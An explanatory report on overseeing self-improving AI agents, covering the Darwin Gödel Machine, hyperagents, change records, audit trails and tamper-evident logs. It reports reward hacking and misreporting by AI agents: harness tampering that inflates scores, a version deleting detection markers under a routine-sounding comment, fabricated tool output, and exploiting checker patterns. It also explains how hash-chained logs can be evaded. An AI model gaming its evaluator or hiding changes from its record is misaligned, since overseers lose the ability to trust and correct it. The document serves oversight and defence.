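# Human oversight of self-improving AI systems: tracking the direction of change, the limits of reviewers, and audit trails for self-modification

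## How self-improving AI systems change themselves

A self-improving AI system alters part of itself, tests the altered copy, and builds its next alterations on the copies that do well. I. J. Good discussed such machines in the 1960s, but work on them stayed mostly theoretical until language models could write working code. That ability mattered because most of an AI agent is code and text. An agent here means a language model plus its harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model run commands, open files and check its work over many steps.

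A change, or self-modification, is one edit or a set of edits applied together to the harness or to the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A version is the state of the system after a change. Later versions inherit that change, and a version's lineage is the chain of earlier versions it descends from.

A reviewer of ordinary software can ask the programmer why they made a change. A self-improving system may make eighty changes in two weeks with no programmer to ask, and some of those changes may affect how it makes later ones.

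### The loop

The clearest example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang and colleagues used test scores instead. This makes the system possible to build, but it also means that confidence in any change depends on the quality of the tests.

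A run begins with one simple agent, a language model with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files or overwrites them entirely. The model's weights stay frozen throughout the run. The program then repeats five steps.

1. Propose a change. The program picks a parent from the archive, its store of all working versions so far. A separate model (OpenAI's o1) reads the logs of the parent's work on the tests and writes up one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make it.
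2. Run the new version. The edited copy, a candidate, starts up as an agent in its own right inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits.
3. Score it. The candidate attempts ten coding tasks, then fifty more if it passes that stage. On one benchmark the strongest candidates go on to 200. The tests and scoring code together are the evaluator.
4. Select. A gate, meaning a fixed check that every candidate must pass, admits any candidate that compiles and can still edit code. The candidate does not have to beat its parent.
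5. Pass it on. Any admitted version can become a parent, and its children start from its complete code, including every change it inherited.

The rule for choosing parents matters as much as the gate. Each version has a weight w = s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with the version's score α along an S-shaped curve, and h = 1/(1 + n) falls as n, the number of its working children, grows. A version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so strong versions produce more children, but weak ones always keep some chance of being chosen. For example, a childless version that solves 50% of the tasks has a weight of 0.5, roughly ten times that of a childless version that solves 20% (0.047). After nine working children, the stronger version's weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

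After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute scores are long out of date, but the gains came only from changes to the harness. On the small subset of Polyglot tasks used to guide selection, the score reached 38.0%, compared with 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Some of that gap probably comes from picking the best of many versions on a few dozen tasks.

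Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the machine with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here are for the small subset, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest version only | 23.0% | 14.0% |

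Removing the archive lowers performance most, because a bad edit then affects every later agent. Bad edits are common. Even in the full system, only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. The two middle rows are harder to interpret because repeat runs are reported only for the full system on Polyglot (three runs, mean 40.7%, standard deviation 2.3 points). A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

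### What can change, and how easily a person can inspect it

Prompts are plain English, so anyone can read a change to one, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine and had it predict, among other tasks, whether conferences had accepted particular research papers. Between versions 64 and 66 of one run, the share of papers it predicted were accepted rose from 53% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. In its stored notes, the system attributed this to new wording in the prompt, such as "critical yet fair". *AskALCF* (2026), a paper on a self-improving help system for supercomputer users, cautions that small prompt changes can also interact with the randomness in a model's output and produce gains that do not replicate.

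A self-improving system's memory is also text, and later versions act on it. The system in *Hyperagents* kept notes containing scores, guesses about causes, and plans for the next change. A reader can check any one note in a minute, but working out which later changes relied on a wrong guess takes much longer.

Changes to tools and control code (the code that decides what the agent does in what order) appear as diffs, line-by-line comparisons of old and new that programmers read every day. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave its file editor the ability to view selected lines and replace a single string. It also added a check to its control code to confirm that a proposed fix changed source files and not only tests. Both edits are easy to follow. But Zhang and colleagues found with the editing tools that two implementations of the same feature can perform very differently, so a reviewer who understands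 the purpose of a change still cannot infer its effect.

The effect also depends on the underlying model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, while the best agent from the Polyglot run raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3%. The paper presents both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result looks like weak support.

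Some systems change themselves without editing their files. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching, or replacing functions in a program while it runs. A reviewer who reads only the source files may miss such a change. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues more generally that self-modification is "invisible and irreversible" in conventional designs. It proposes storing an agent's rules and behaviours as logged events, so that people can replay a run as it stood before any change. This is a design argument that nobody has yet tested on a self-improving agent.

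Some systems can also change their improvement procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt used to diagnose failures and suggest the next edit, and the system cannot edit that prompt. A hyperagent combines a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both in one editable program. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. In the experiments, it built a performance tracker, a persistent memory, and a planner that made bolder changes when many rounds remained. It could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for choosing parent agents.

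The meta agent, the part of the system that makes the changes, is hard to inspect because its effects appear in descendants. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. The hyperagents scored 0.0 at first, but after fifty rounds their best descendants scored a median of 0.630 across five runs. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. A reviewer who looked at the initial scores would not have seen this difference.

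Changes to weights are the hardest to review, because retraining shifts a vast number of values that have no individual meaning a reader could check, whereas a changed prompt shows up as a few altered sentences. Reviewers have to rely on the training data, the training code and tests of behaviour instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents don't change weights, but other systems do, using data that they generate themselves.

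### When a company's models help build the next ones

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" both for these systems and for work inside the large AI companies, where a model helps staff build a different, newer model, so the two are easy to confuse. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserve the phrase for AI systems that design, build and train their own successors without humans driving each step. As Fortune (2026) reported in June, they wrote that AI had not yet reached that point, although Claude by then wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

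In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Led" meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Other companies use the phrase for any AI feedback into model improvement, so companies' claims may not be comparable.

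*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over most of one activity and little of another. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic project in which people chose the problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. AI agents then worked on it for more than 800 cumulative hours and came close to solving it, whereas two researchers had made modest progress in about a week.

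This difference matters for oversight. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one program, and its developers can list which parts are fixed. A company's loop runs through many staff decisions about what to train and release, and it ends in a new set of weights. *AskALCF* falls in between. Experts correct the system and write down their reasons, the system turns these into harness changes, and people approve every change that reaches users.

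### How far the word "evolution" fits

The builders of these systems describe them in evolutionary terms, and much of the comparison fits. Code edits supply variation, children inherit their parents' code, and scores influence which lineages grow. The archive preserves diversity as a population does. In the lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench, agents scored below their parents twice, at rounds 4 and 56, and a search that built only on the current best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

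Unlike biological mutation, which is undirected, a self-improving model can examine failures, design a fix and pass it directly to its successors. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model three kinds of evolution. In the Darwinian case, behaviour is fixed at birth, and a population adapts only as better-suited lines multiply. In the Lamarckian case, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In the agent-directed case, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best, and decide how many to try. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, so intuitions from biology are likely to underestimate how quickly these systems can change.

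Self-improving systems can also change the rule for choosing which agents become parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the system replaced it with a known type of formula that balances choosing high-scoring agents against choosing those rarely picked before. Average test scores were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with a human-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, and at this scale the system did not beat the human-written rule.

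Then there is the evaluator. Organisms live or die by actual outcomes, whereas an agent's survival depends on a test that somebody wrote and may have written badly. In Lo and Zhao's model, action A pays off with probability p and action B pays off otherwise. A lineage chooses A with probability f. It grows fastest when f = p, and for any other f its loss of expected log growth per generation is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

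Suppose p is 0.7 but the evaluator rewards f = 0.5. The lineage settles at 0.5, R is about 0.08, and the lineage grows roughly 8% less each generation than it could, while its measured score looks excellent. Lo and Zhao prove that, in general, the true loss does not vanish when the target is wrong, and trying more variants only gets the lineage to the wrong value sooner. In their model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, perhaps slowly. Their proof covers a world with two possible actions and is not a measurement of any AI system, but the mechanism looks ordinary.

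### Oversight, and the gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as an actor understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the outputs they want. The definition also fits self-improving agents fairly well. Someone who approves a change they cannot follow has control without understanding, while someone who reads even an excellent log a month after the system went live at best understands the change too late to control it.

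Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve, which can fall short of capacity if an organisation skips reviews to save money or through neglect. If 80 changes need a careful reading and a team could read 60 but reads only 20, the gap is 60.

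Automation both narrows and widens the oversight gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, can be monitored constantly in ways human staff would not accept, and can free researchers' time for review. They also produce far more work to review, some of it hard to follow, and people who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. Chan and colleagues describe these effects and propose ways to measure them, but do not estimate the net effect.

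Reviewing changes one at a time can miss drift, a gradual shift in behaviour over many versions that nobody decided on. A reviewer can confirm that each of eighty edits does what its description says and did not lower the score, and still not know how the eightieth version differs from the first.

A bad change can also persist through many later versions. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers four self-improving systems and one automated-research system, and reports harness tampering in all of them. Harness tampering is a change that raises the recorded score, or breaks an integrity rule, without improving ability. In the two systems with long runs, some early tampering was still in the ancestry of the final agents dozens of iterations later. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system removed markers its developers used to detect faked tool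 use, and that they caught it because the archive let them trace every change.

Judging a single change by its immediate result can also undervalue it, since performance dipped twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, accounts for this by guiding selection with a measure taken over a clade, meaning a version and all its descendants. An overseer can assess risk the same way, by examining the versions that descend from a change as well as the change's immediate effects.

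## What to record about each change

A change record is the log entry for one change. It lists what changed and why, the parent version, the results, and who or what accepted the change. The audit trail is the full set of these records, kept so that someone can later reconstruct and check the system's history. Since there is no programmer to ask, whatever the record leaves out is probably lost. By the time a problem shows up, the system may have built forty versions on top of the change that caused it.

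### The fields

| Field | What it holds | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | The version the system edited, and any others it consulted | Which versions inherited this change? |
| Exact difference | The full line-by-line diff | What changed that the description leaves out? |
| Stated reason | The failure the change addresses, with a pointer into the logs | Was there a real problem, and does the edit address it? |
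| Predicted effect | Tasks expected to improve, and tasks at risk | Did the score rise for the expected reason? |
| Evaluator version | Tests, scoring code, time limits, any judge model and its prompt | Is this score comparable with an earlier one? |
| Per-task results | Every attempt at every task, for parent and child | What got worse while the average rose? |
| Accepted by | The rule and its version, or a person's name | Did anybody read this change? |
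| Model version and seeds | Exact model release and settings, random seeds, number of attempts | Did the harness cause the gain, or did the model? |
| Rollback target | A stored copy of the version to return to | What exactly can the team restore? |

Without a record of each version's parent, auditors may be unable to tell which tampering a later version inherited. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* describes running an AI auditor over the published runs of several systems. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents, the researchers could follow parent links back from the final best agents, which still carried an average of 3.5 and 5.2 tampering findings, respectively. They could not do this for ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), an earlier system that searches for better agent designs and collects them in an archive, because its public files lack the metadata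 to link parents to children. The auditor flagged 84.6% of ADAS iterations, the highest rate of any system, but the researchers could report only an average of 1.12 findings per iteration, not whether the best agent inherited any of the 145 findings. The auditor missed about a quarter of the tampering that the researchers planted in a test set, but even a better auditor would need a short parent identifier for each version to trace what the best ADAS agent inherited.

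A change may have more than one parent. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes new harnesses with access to the files of every earlier attempt, and no rule picks a parent. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round and drew on more than 20 earlier candidates, so recording a single parent would misdescribe the change. A file-access log lists the versions the agent consulted without relying on the agent's own account.

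The record needs the full diff because a summary can be accurate and still omit the important part. *Auditing Harness Tampering* describes a mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk.

A model's stated reason for a change is a claim, and it is more credible when it cites evidence. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a record that the agent cannot edit lists the case, the metric and the improvement that justified each accepted change. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), which applies a similar loop to benchmark design, requires each proposal to include evidence, the expected direction of the score, risks and a rollback plan.

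The evaluator field has to record more than "passed". Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined a gate on their own platform, which repairs deployed agents automatically. The gate used a language model as a judge to score the diversity of training sets, and the prompt told it to mark down sets dominated by a few tasks. The deployed judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the set, and reported no error. Two larger models given the same inputs did respond to the imbalance. A reader can discover a failure like this only if the record names the judge model, its prompt and the request settings. On that platform, three of the settings the gate relied on had silently failed to take effect. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that each reuse of an earlier result repeats a validation made under different conditions. The evaluator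 field lets a reader see how different those conditions were.

The model's settings belong in the record along with its name. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, ran a self-improving loop on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The resulting harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 7.3 points at the high reasoning setting used during the search, but by only 2.3 points at medium or extra-high. A record that listed only "GPT-5.4" would not explain that five-point difference.

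Random seeds can reproduce the order of tasks or the choice of a parent, but they seldom reproduce a model's answers. In a control run where Wang and Qi changed nothing, 8% of task outcomes still differed from the first run. The record therefore needs to include the number of attempts per task, and preferably the saved responses.

Wang and Qi also tested whether a stored rollback target helps, using simulated airline customer-service conversations. After they restored a saved prompt, the agent's results matched its original results as closely as two runs of an unchanged agent match each other. When the system had to write its own undo, agreement was 16 percentage points lower. Restoring a prompt does not reverse past outcomes, and while the changes were live, they altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. The record should therefore include when each version went into and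 out of service.

### Predictions that a reader can check

Most logs record a result and an explanation together, after the fact, and almost any result can attract a plausible explanation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, make the system commit itself beforehand. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays four roles in their loop: it summarises the logs, identifies what to work on, writes candidate changes, and criticises them. Fixed checks then decide what to accept. Every candidate comes with a change manifest, a structured file containing:

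- an identifier and the type of edit (prompt, tool, configuration or control code);
- the files changed, with a one-line summary for each;
- capability evidence, meaning output that the model actually observed and that shows the mechanism works;
- the tasks the edit should fix, the tasks it should make more reliable, and the tasks it might break;
- an attribution signature, meaning something that must appear in the next round's logs if the edit had any effect.

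For example, in round 10 of one run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and file reading, the agent's Wikipedia requests were coming back empty. Candidate C-R10-02 added a tool that fetched articles through Wikipedia's API. As capability evidence, its manifest cited a request that returned 10,529 characters where the old tool had returned none. The manifest named five tasks the change would fix and two it would stabilise, listed none at risk, and gave at least one call to the new tool as the signature. After the change, the share of tasks solved rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, the new tool ran on its target tasks, and five of the seven named tasks went from failing to passing.

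The score alone would have been weak evidence. A gain of five tasks out of 103 is about the size of the 5% swing that counts as noise under the HarnessX settings. The same candidate also undid a change from round 9 that had lowered the score by about three tasks, so the new tool may account for only part of the gain. The named tasks and logged tool calls make the case for the tool much stronger, but they don't settle it. A review of the logs one round later showed that some of the newly solved tasks had been passed by exploiting patterns in the answers that the checker accepts.

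Lin and colleagues' system also attaches a manifest to every edit. They compared the manifests' predictions with the results over nine rounds, measuring precision (the share of predicted outcomes that happened) and recall (the share of actual outcomes that the system had predicted).

| Prediction | Precision | Random guess | Recall | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
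| Tasks the edit will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

These figures come from a single run with one model, so they may not carry over to newer ones. The system was about five times better than chance at naming the tasks it would fix, but it failed to predict nearly nine in ten of the tasks it broke, so an empty "at risk" list gives an overseer almost no information.

HarnessX's hit rate counts only the predicted improvements, so it wouldn't reflect damage to tasks that nobody named. HarnessX partly remedies this with a separate file that lists every task that got worse since the previous round. But a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, so the file doesn't list a task that slips from two successes to one. Storing every attempt avoids this problem.

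The published manifest has no field for the evaluator, the model or the seeds. Within a single HarnessX run this does little harm, because the evaluator and task model normally stay fixed. Someone comparing two runs a few months apart would need all three.

### Why rejected candidates belong in the trail

HarnessX archives every rejected candidate with the reason for its rejection. Its planning stage reads the archive to avoid proposing the same failures again. Overseers also have other reasons to want such an archive.

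One reason to record rejected changes is that useless edits can be accepted by chance. HarnessX proposes four candidates a round for up to 15 rounds, or up to 60 in a run. Suppose each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing the gate by luck. If all 60 were useless, three would pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A reader who sees only three accepted changes can't tell whether they came from four attempts or sixty.

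Rejected candidates can also serve as controls. In round 10, HarnessX rejected a candidate, C-R10-01, that only undid the round 9 change. A reviewer could measure how much the Wikipedia tool contributed by running that candidate and comparing the results. Rejected candidates also matter if a system repeatedly proposes edits to its own scoring code and a gate blocks them each time. The accepted history then shows no sign of the attempts, and the most important information for an overseer is in the record of rejected candidates.

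Wang and Qi's platform can accept, reject or refuse a change. It refuses when it cannot decide without a person, either because nobody has measured how reliable the checker is or because the old version no longer exists. The log entry names the missing condition. Without that detail, a change waiting for a decision looks the same as one the system abandoned.

### Three ways to store the history

Git, the version control program most programmers already use, suits harness changes well. Lin and colleagues keep seven kinds of harness component as separate files and make one commit, or saved change, per logical edit. This gives them readable diffs and lets them undo changes to a single file. Harness files are small, so keeping even hundreds of versions takes very little storage. Git restores the files of any version exactly, but it doesn't save the model's responses, so finding out how an old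 version behaved means running it again, and the results may differ. Git also doesn't track anything outside the repository, such as notes in a database, functions that the agent replaced while running, or a provider's update to the model.

An event log instead stores what happened. Yohei Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* presents ActiveGraph, software that writes every action to an append-only log, where it can add entries but never change old ones. Each event has an identifier, a type, contents, a timestamp, the component that produced it, and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. The system's current state is the result of replaying the log from the beginning. Because models may answer the same question differently each time, ActiveGraph saves each response under a hash, a short code computed from the entire request. When a replay reaches an identical request, it uses the saved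 response instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, the program compares the replay with the original event by event and stops at the first difference.

In Nakajima's demonstration, an investment-research agent generated 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced identical logs. Both runs used pre-recorded responses, so this tests the record-keeping but does not show whether a live agent would repeat itself. The software can also fork a run, so someone who wants to try a different setting at step 150 of a 200-step run only has to run the steps from there on.

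Nakajima hasn't tested any of this on a self-improving agent, and the design has drawbacks. Storage grows with every model response. The software has no checkpoints yet, so replay always starts from the first event, even in a log of a million. The agent's code must not read the clock or generate its own random numbers, and nothing catches a violation until a strict replay fails. If the agent sent an email, replay can reproduce the record but cannot unsend the email. Nakajima also leaves open how to order events when several agents write at once. For self-improvement, replay is limited to showing what an old version did, because the log has no saved responses for new inputs. Editing a prompt also changes the hash of every later request that contains it, so testing the edit means paying for those calls again.

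Periodic snapshots copy the whole system, including files, databases, installed software and, where relevant, weights. They capture much of what git misses and are simple to restore, but they don't record the individual changes made between copies. If a team takes a snapshot every ten versions, the difference between two neighbouring snapshots combines up to ten changes, and an edit added in version 42 and removed in version 47 appears in no snapshot.

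| Method | Cost | What a reader gets back | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | Very low for text | Exact files of any version; behaviour only by rerunning it | Model responses, databases, changes made while running |
| Event log | Grows with every response; replay slows as the log lengthens | The recorded run, event by event | Outside effects, new inputs, simultaneous writers |
| Snapshots | Size of the full state times the number of copies | The whole state at each snapshot | Anything between snapshots, and the reasons for it |

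For a system that edits only its harness, the best choice is probably to combine version control for the files, saved model and tool responses for every scored run, and occasional snapshots of whatever is outside the repository. All three depend on preventing the system from editing the history, which is a separate problem of tamper-proof storage.

### Changes to weights

Nobody can read a diff between two sets of weights, so the record has to describe how the new weights were produced and how the new model behaves.

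*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes keeping a signed, append-only log of every intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), every change the system makes to its own training code, and every dataset it generates or selects for itself. It also proposes that training code the system has rewritten should itself give reproducible results. This is a harder condition, and the paper acknowledges that perhaps no proposed design meets it.

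The record of a training update needs to list the attempts used, each with its model and harness version. For example, HarnessX has an optional mode that trains a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on logs from the system's own attempts while it continues to edit the harness. On GAIA, each update draws on 824 attempts from the latest four rounds, made by several versions of the model under several versions of the harness. The pool then drops its oldest entries to make room, so a record that said only "trained on recent logs" would not identify the training data a month later.

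The record should include a copy of the settings file that the run actually loaded, not a description of the method. Chen and colleagues' training formula, for example, includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would reassure a reader concerned about drift, but they set that penalty to zero in their experiments. They report this, and there is nothing improper about it.

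A checkpoint fingerprint is a hash of the weights file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so reviewers can use it to check whether the model now in use is the one that passed the tests. The fingerprint does not describe behaviour, so the record also needs test results for the old and new checkpoints on the same tasks, with several attempts at each. Some of those tasks should be kept out of training. Training raised the small model's best GAIA score from 37.4% to 41.7%, but the training data came from the same tasks, so readers can infer little from the gain about what else changed.

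Checkpoints take up a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, so eighty copies need about 11 terabytes. A team might reasonably delete some, but it should always keep the one it would return to. Wang and Qi point out that if a team trains a model further without keeping an earlier copy, any attempt to reverse a bad change has to pass the same gate that approved the change.

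### Summaries, and the way back to the source

A complete trail quickly becomes too long to read, so people will read a summary instead. One HarnessX round on GAIA produces about 10 million tokens of logs (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word), which the first stage of the loop compresses to about 10,000. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the full logs would take about 500 hours to read and the summary about half an hour.

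It is hard to judge from a summary what it leaves out. In a text classification experiment, Lee and colleagues varied what the agent that proposes new harnesses could see. With only code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries raised the median to 34.9%, but the best candidate was worse than without them. With the raw logs, the median was 50.0%. The reader was an AI that could search through files at length, so the size of the effect may not apply to people. Still, the result suggests that summaries drop the details needed to work out why something failed.

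HarnessX did well with summaries, possibly because they can be traced back to their sources. Each round has its own folder containing the proposed manifests, the critic's verdicts, the list of tasks that got worse, a short analysis of each task, and the raw logs. A claim in the overview cites a task analysis, which cites a numbered step in a log. Someone who doubts that Wikipedia requests were coming back empty can open the first attempt at task db4fd70a and look at steps 0 and 1.

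The same model writes the summaries, proposes the changes and criticises them, so a blind spot in one role is likely to recur in the others. A person can guard against this with little effort by picking a few tasks at random each round and comparing the summary with the log.

### A complete record

The following example record is invented. A coding agent attempts each of 60 tasks three times, and a task counts as solved if at least two attempts succeed. Long test output has been filling the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so version 42 trims the output to its last 200 lines.

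| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent version | 41; the editor also opened 29 and 38 |
| Exact difference | run_tests.py, 14 lines added and 2 removed; full diff attached |
| Stated reason | Context window overflowed in 9 of the 24 unsolved tasks; for example task 12, attempt 1, step 31 |
| Predicted effect | Will fix 5, 12, 19, 26, 40, 57. At risk: 17, 52, where errors appear early in long output. Signature: "output trimmed" in the log |
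| Evaluator version | Tests and scoring code, fingerprint 9c41; no judge model; 20 minutes per attempt |
| Per-task results | 36 solved before, 40 after. Newly solved: 5, 12, 19, 23, 31, 40, 44. Newly failed: 8, 17, 33. All 360 attempts on file |
| Accepted by | Rule 3 (net gain of three or more tasks, no edits to test files). No person read it |
| Model version and seeds | Release of 14 September, high reasoning; task-order seeds 101 to 103; responses saved |
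| Rollback target | Full copy of version 41, fingerprint 5be0 |

Four of the six predicted fixes came true. If seven of the 24 unsolved tasks had simply flipped at random, the six named tasks would have included 6 × 7/24 = 1.75 of them on average. The chance of four or more is

P = [C(7,4)·C(17,2) + C(7,5)·C(17,1) + C(7,6)] / C(24,6) ≈ 0.04,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The edit therefore probably worked for the reason given. The warning about task 17 was right, but tasks 8 and 33 broke without warning. A reader who opens those two logs finds that the agent missed an error message at the top of the output, which the new code had cut off.

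Suppose that at version 70 someone asks why the agent keeps overlooking early error messages. A search of the trail for changes to test output leads to version 42, where the list of newly failed tasks includes two examples. Nobody noticed the problem at the time because the score went up. Suppose also that at version 45 the team doubled the time limit and the score jumped from 40 to 46. Without the evaluator field, a reader couldn't see that the two scores come from different tests, and version 45 would look like the system's best change.

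## Protecting the record and the tests from the system

One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score in a side experiment on faked tool use by deleting the markers that the test relied on. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside their agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything once its context had grown very long. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. According to Sakana AI, these invented logs then became part of the agent's context, so the agent treated its code as tested.

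The researchers asked the system to evolve agents that would stop doing this. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks, and its code put markers in the log whenever it actually called a tool. If the markers turned up in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 on a task for avoiding imitation, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every model call. The agents had instructions to leave the markers alone. The researchers hid the checking functions from them, having seen more cheating when agents could read those functions.

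Over 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting claimed tool results when no tool had run. Version 114 scored 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, the second of which replaced the markers with a new log format. The code comment for that change, "Use structured format instead of text markers", reads like routine tidying. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker found no imitation whether or not the model was inventing results. The developers caught the edit through the archived lineage.

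The agent could not edit the checker, but it could rewrite its own main file, which produced the markers the checker looked for. The archive belonged to the outer program, which no agent could edit, and it stayed accurate. The system therefore must not be able to edit the code that writes the history or computes the score, or the data that the scoring code reads. Zhang and colleagues also suggest an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, but they have not built one.

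### Accounts, permissions and storage

The simplest protection is to run the system, the recorder and the evaluator under separate accounts. The system's account can write only to its own working folder, while the recorder watches the system and writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, used separate database accounts for the programs that wrote their outside log, and put each agent run in an isolated network whose only exit was a proxy, a relay that logged all traffic. No other outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also keeps keys and policies off the machine where the agent runs.

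Permissions don't constrain a system that gains administrator rights, or people who already have those rights. Append-only storage helps with the first problem. The storage service blocks changes and deletions, so a system that obtains the recorder's password can add junk to the log but can't remove existing entries. An append-only rule inside the agent's software is much weaker, because anyone who can edit the software can edit the rule. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that thirteen kept no record an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it.

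### Hash chains

A hash chain makes edits to old entries visible. The version in *aiAuthZ* computes a hash for each entry from the hash before it, the entry's sequence number and the entry's contents:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, ‖ joins the pieces end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

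The log below is invented, with hashes shortened to four characters. Someone changes entry 2 so that it no longer lists the tasks that version 42 broke.

| Entry | Original contents | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 41 accepted, 36 tasks solved | 7a3f | 7a3f |
| 2 | Version 42 accepted, 40 solved; tasks 8, 17 and 33 newly failed | c41d | 5e82 |
| 3 | Version 43 rejected, 38 solved | 09be | 61f0 |

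Anyone who recomputes the chain finds that entry 2 now hashes to 5e82, but the log has c41d. The editor can replace c41d with 5e82, but entry 3's hash depends on entry 2's, so entry 3 then hashes to 61f0 instead of the logged 09be. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every hash from the changed entry to the end of the log.

Recomputing the later hashes takes a computer a fraction of a second, so a plain hash chain only catches an editor who can't rewrite the later entries. Adding a secret key to the calculation makes rewriting harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a keyed chain on logs of ten entries, with five kinds of tampering and 100 attempts at each. The check caught all 500, including attempts that forged one entry's hash and adjusted the next entry to match. But these attackers didn't have the key. If the system being recorded can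 read the key, it can produce a valid chain for any history.

The test also deleted entries only from the middle of the log. Deleting the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, even if nobody has stolen the key. This is an obvious gap for a self-improving system, because the newest entries are often the ones someone would most want to remove.

Hash chains also seem to conflict with deleting personal data, which a log of tool calls may contain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing the chain over short digests of the sensitive contents, so an operator can later erase the contents without invalidating the chain. The erasure is logged as a separate entry.

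### A witness outside the organisation

An outside witness that holds the latest hash and the number of entries can detect both a full rewrite and a shortened log. In the example, a witness that received "entry 3, 09be" would notice both the rewritten log, which ends in 61f0, and a log that stops at entry 2. The witness needs only the hash and the entry count, so a company doesn't have to reveal its code. The witness could be an auditor, a public timestamping service or a published log.

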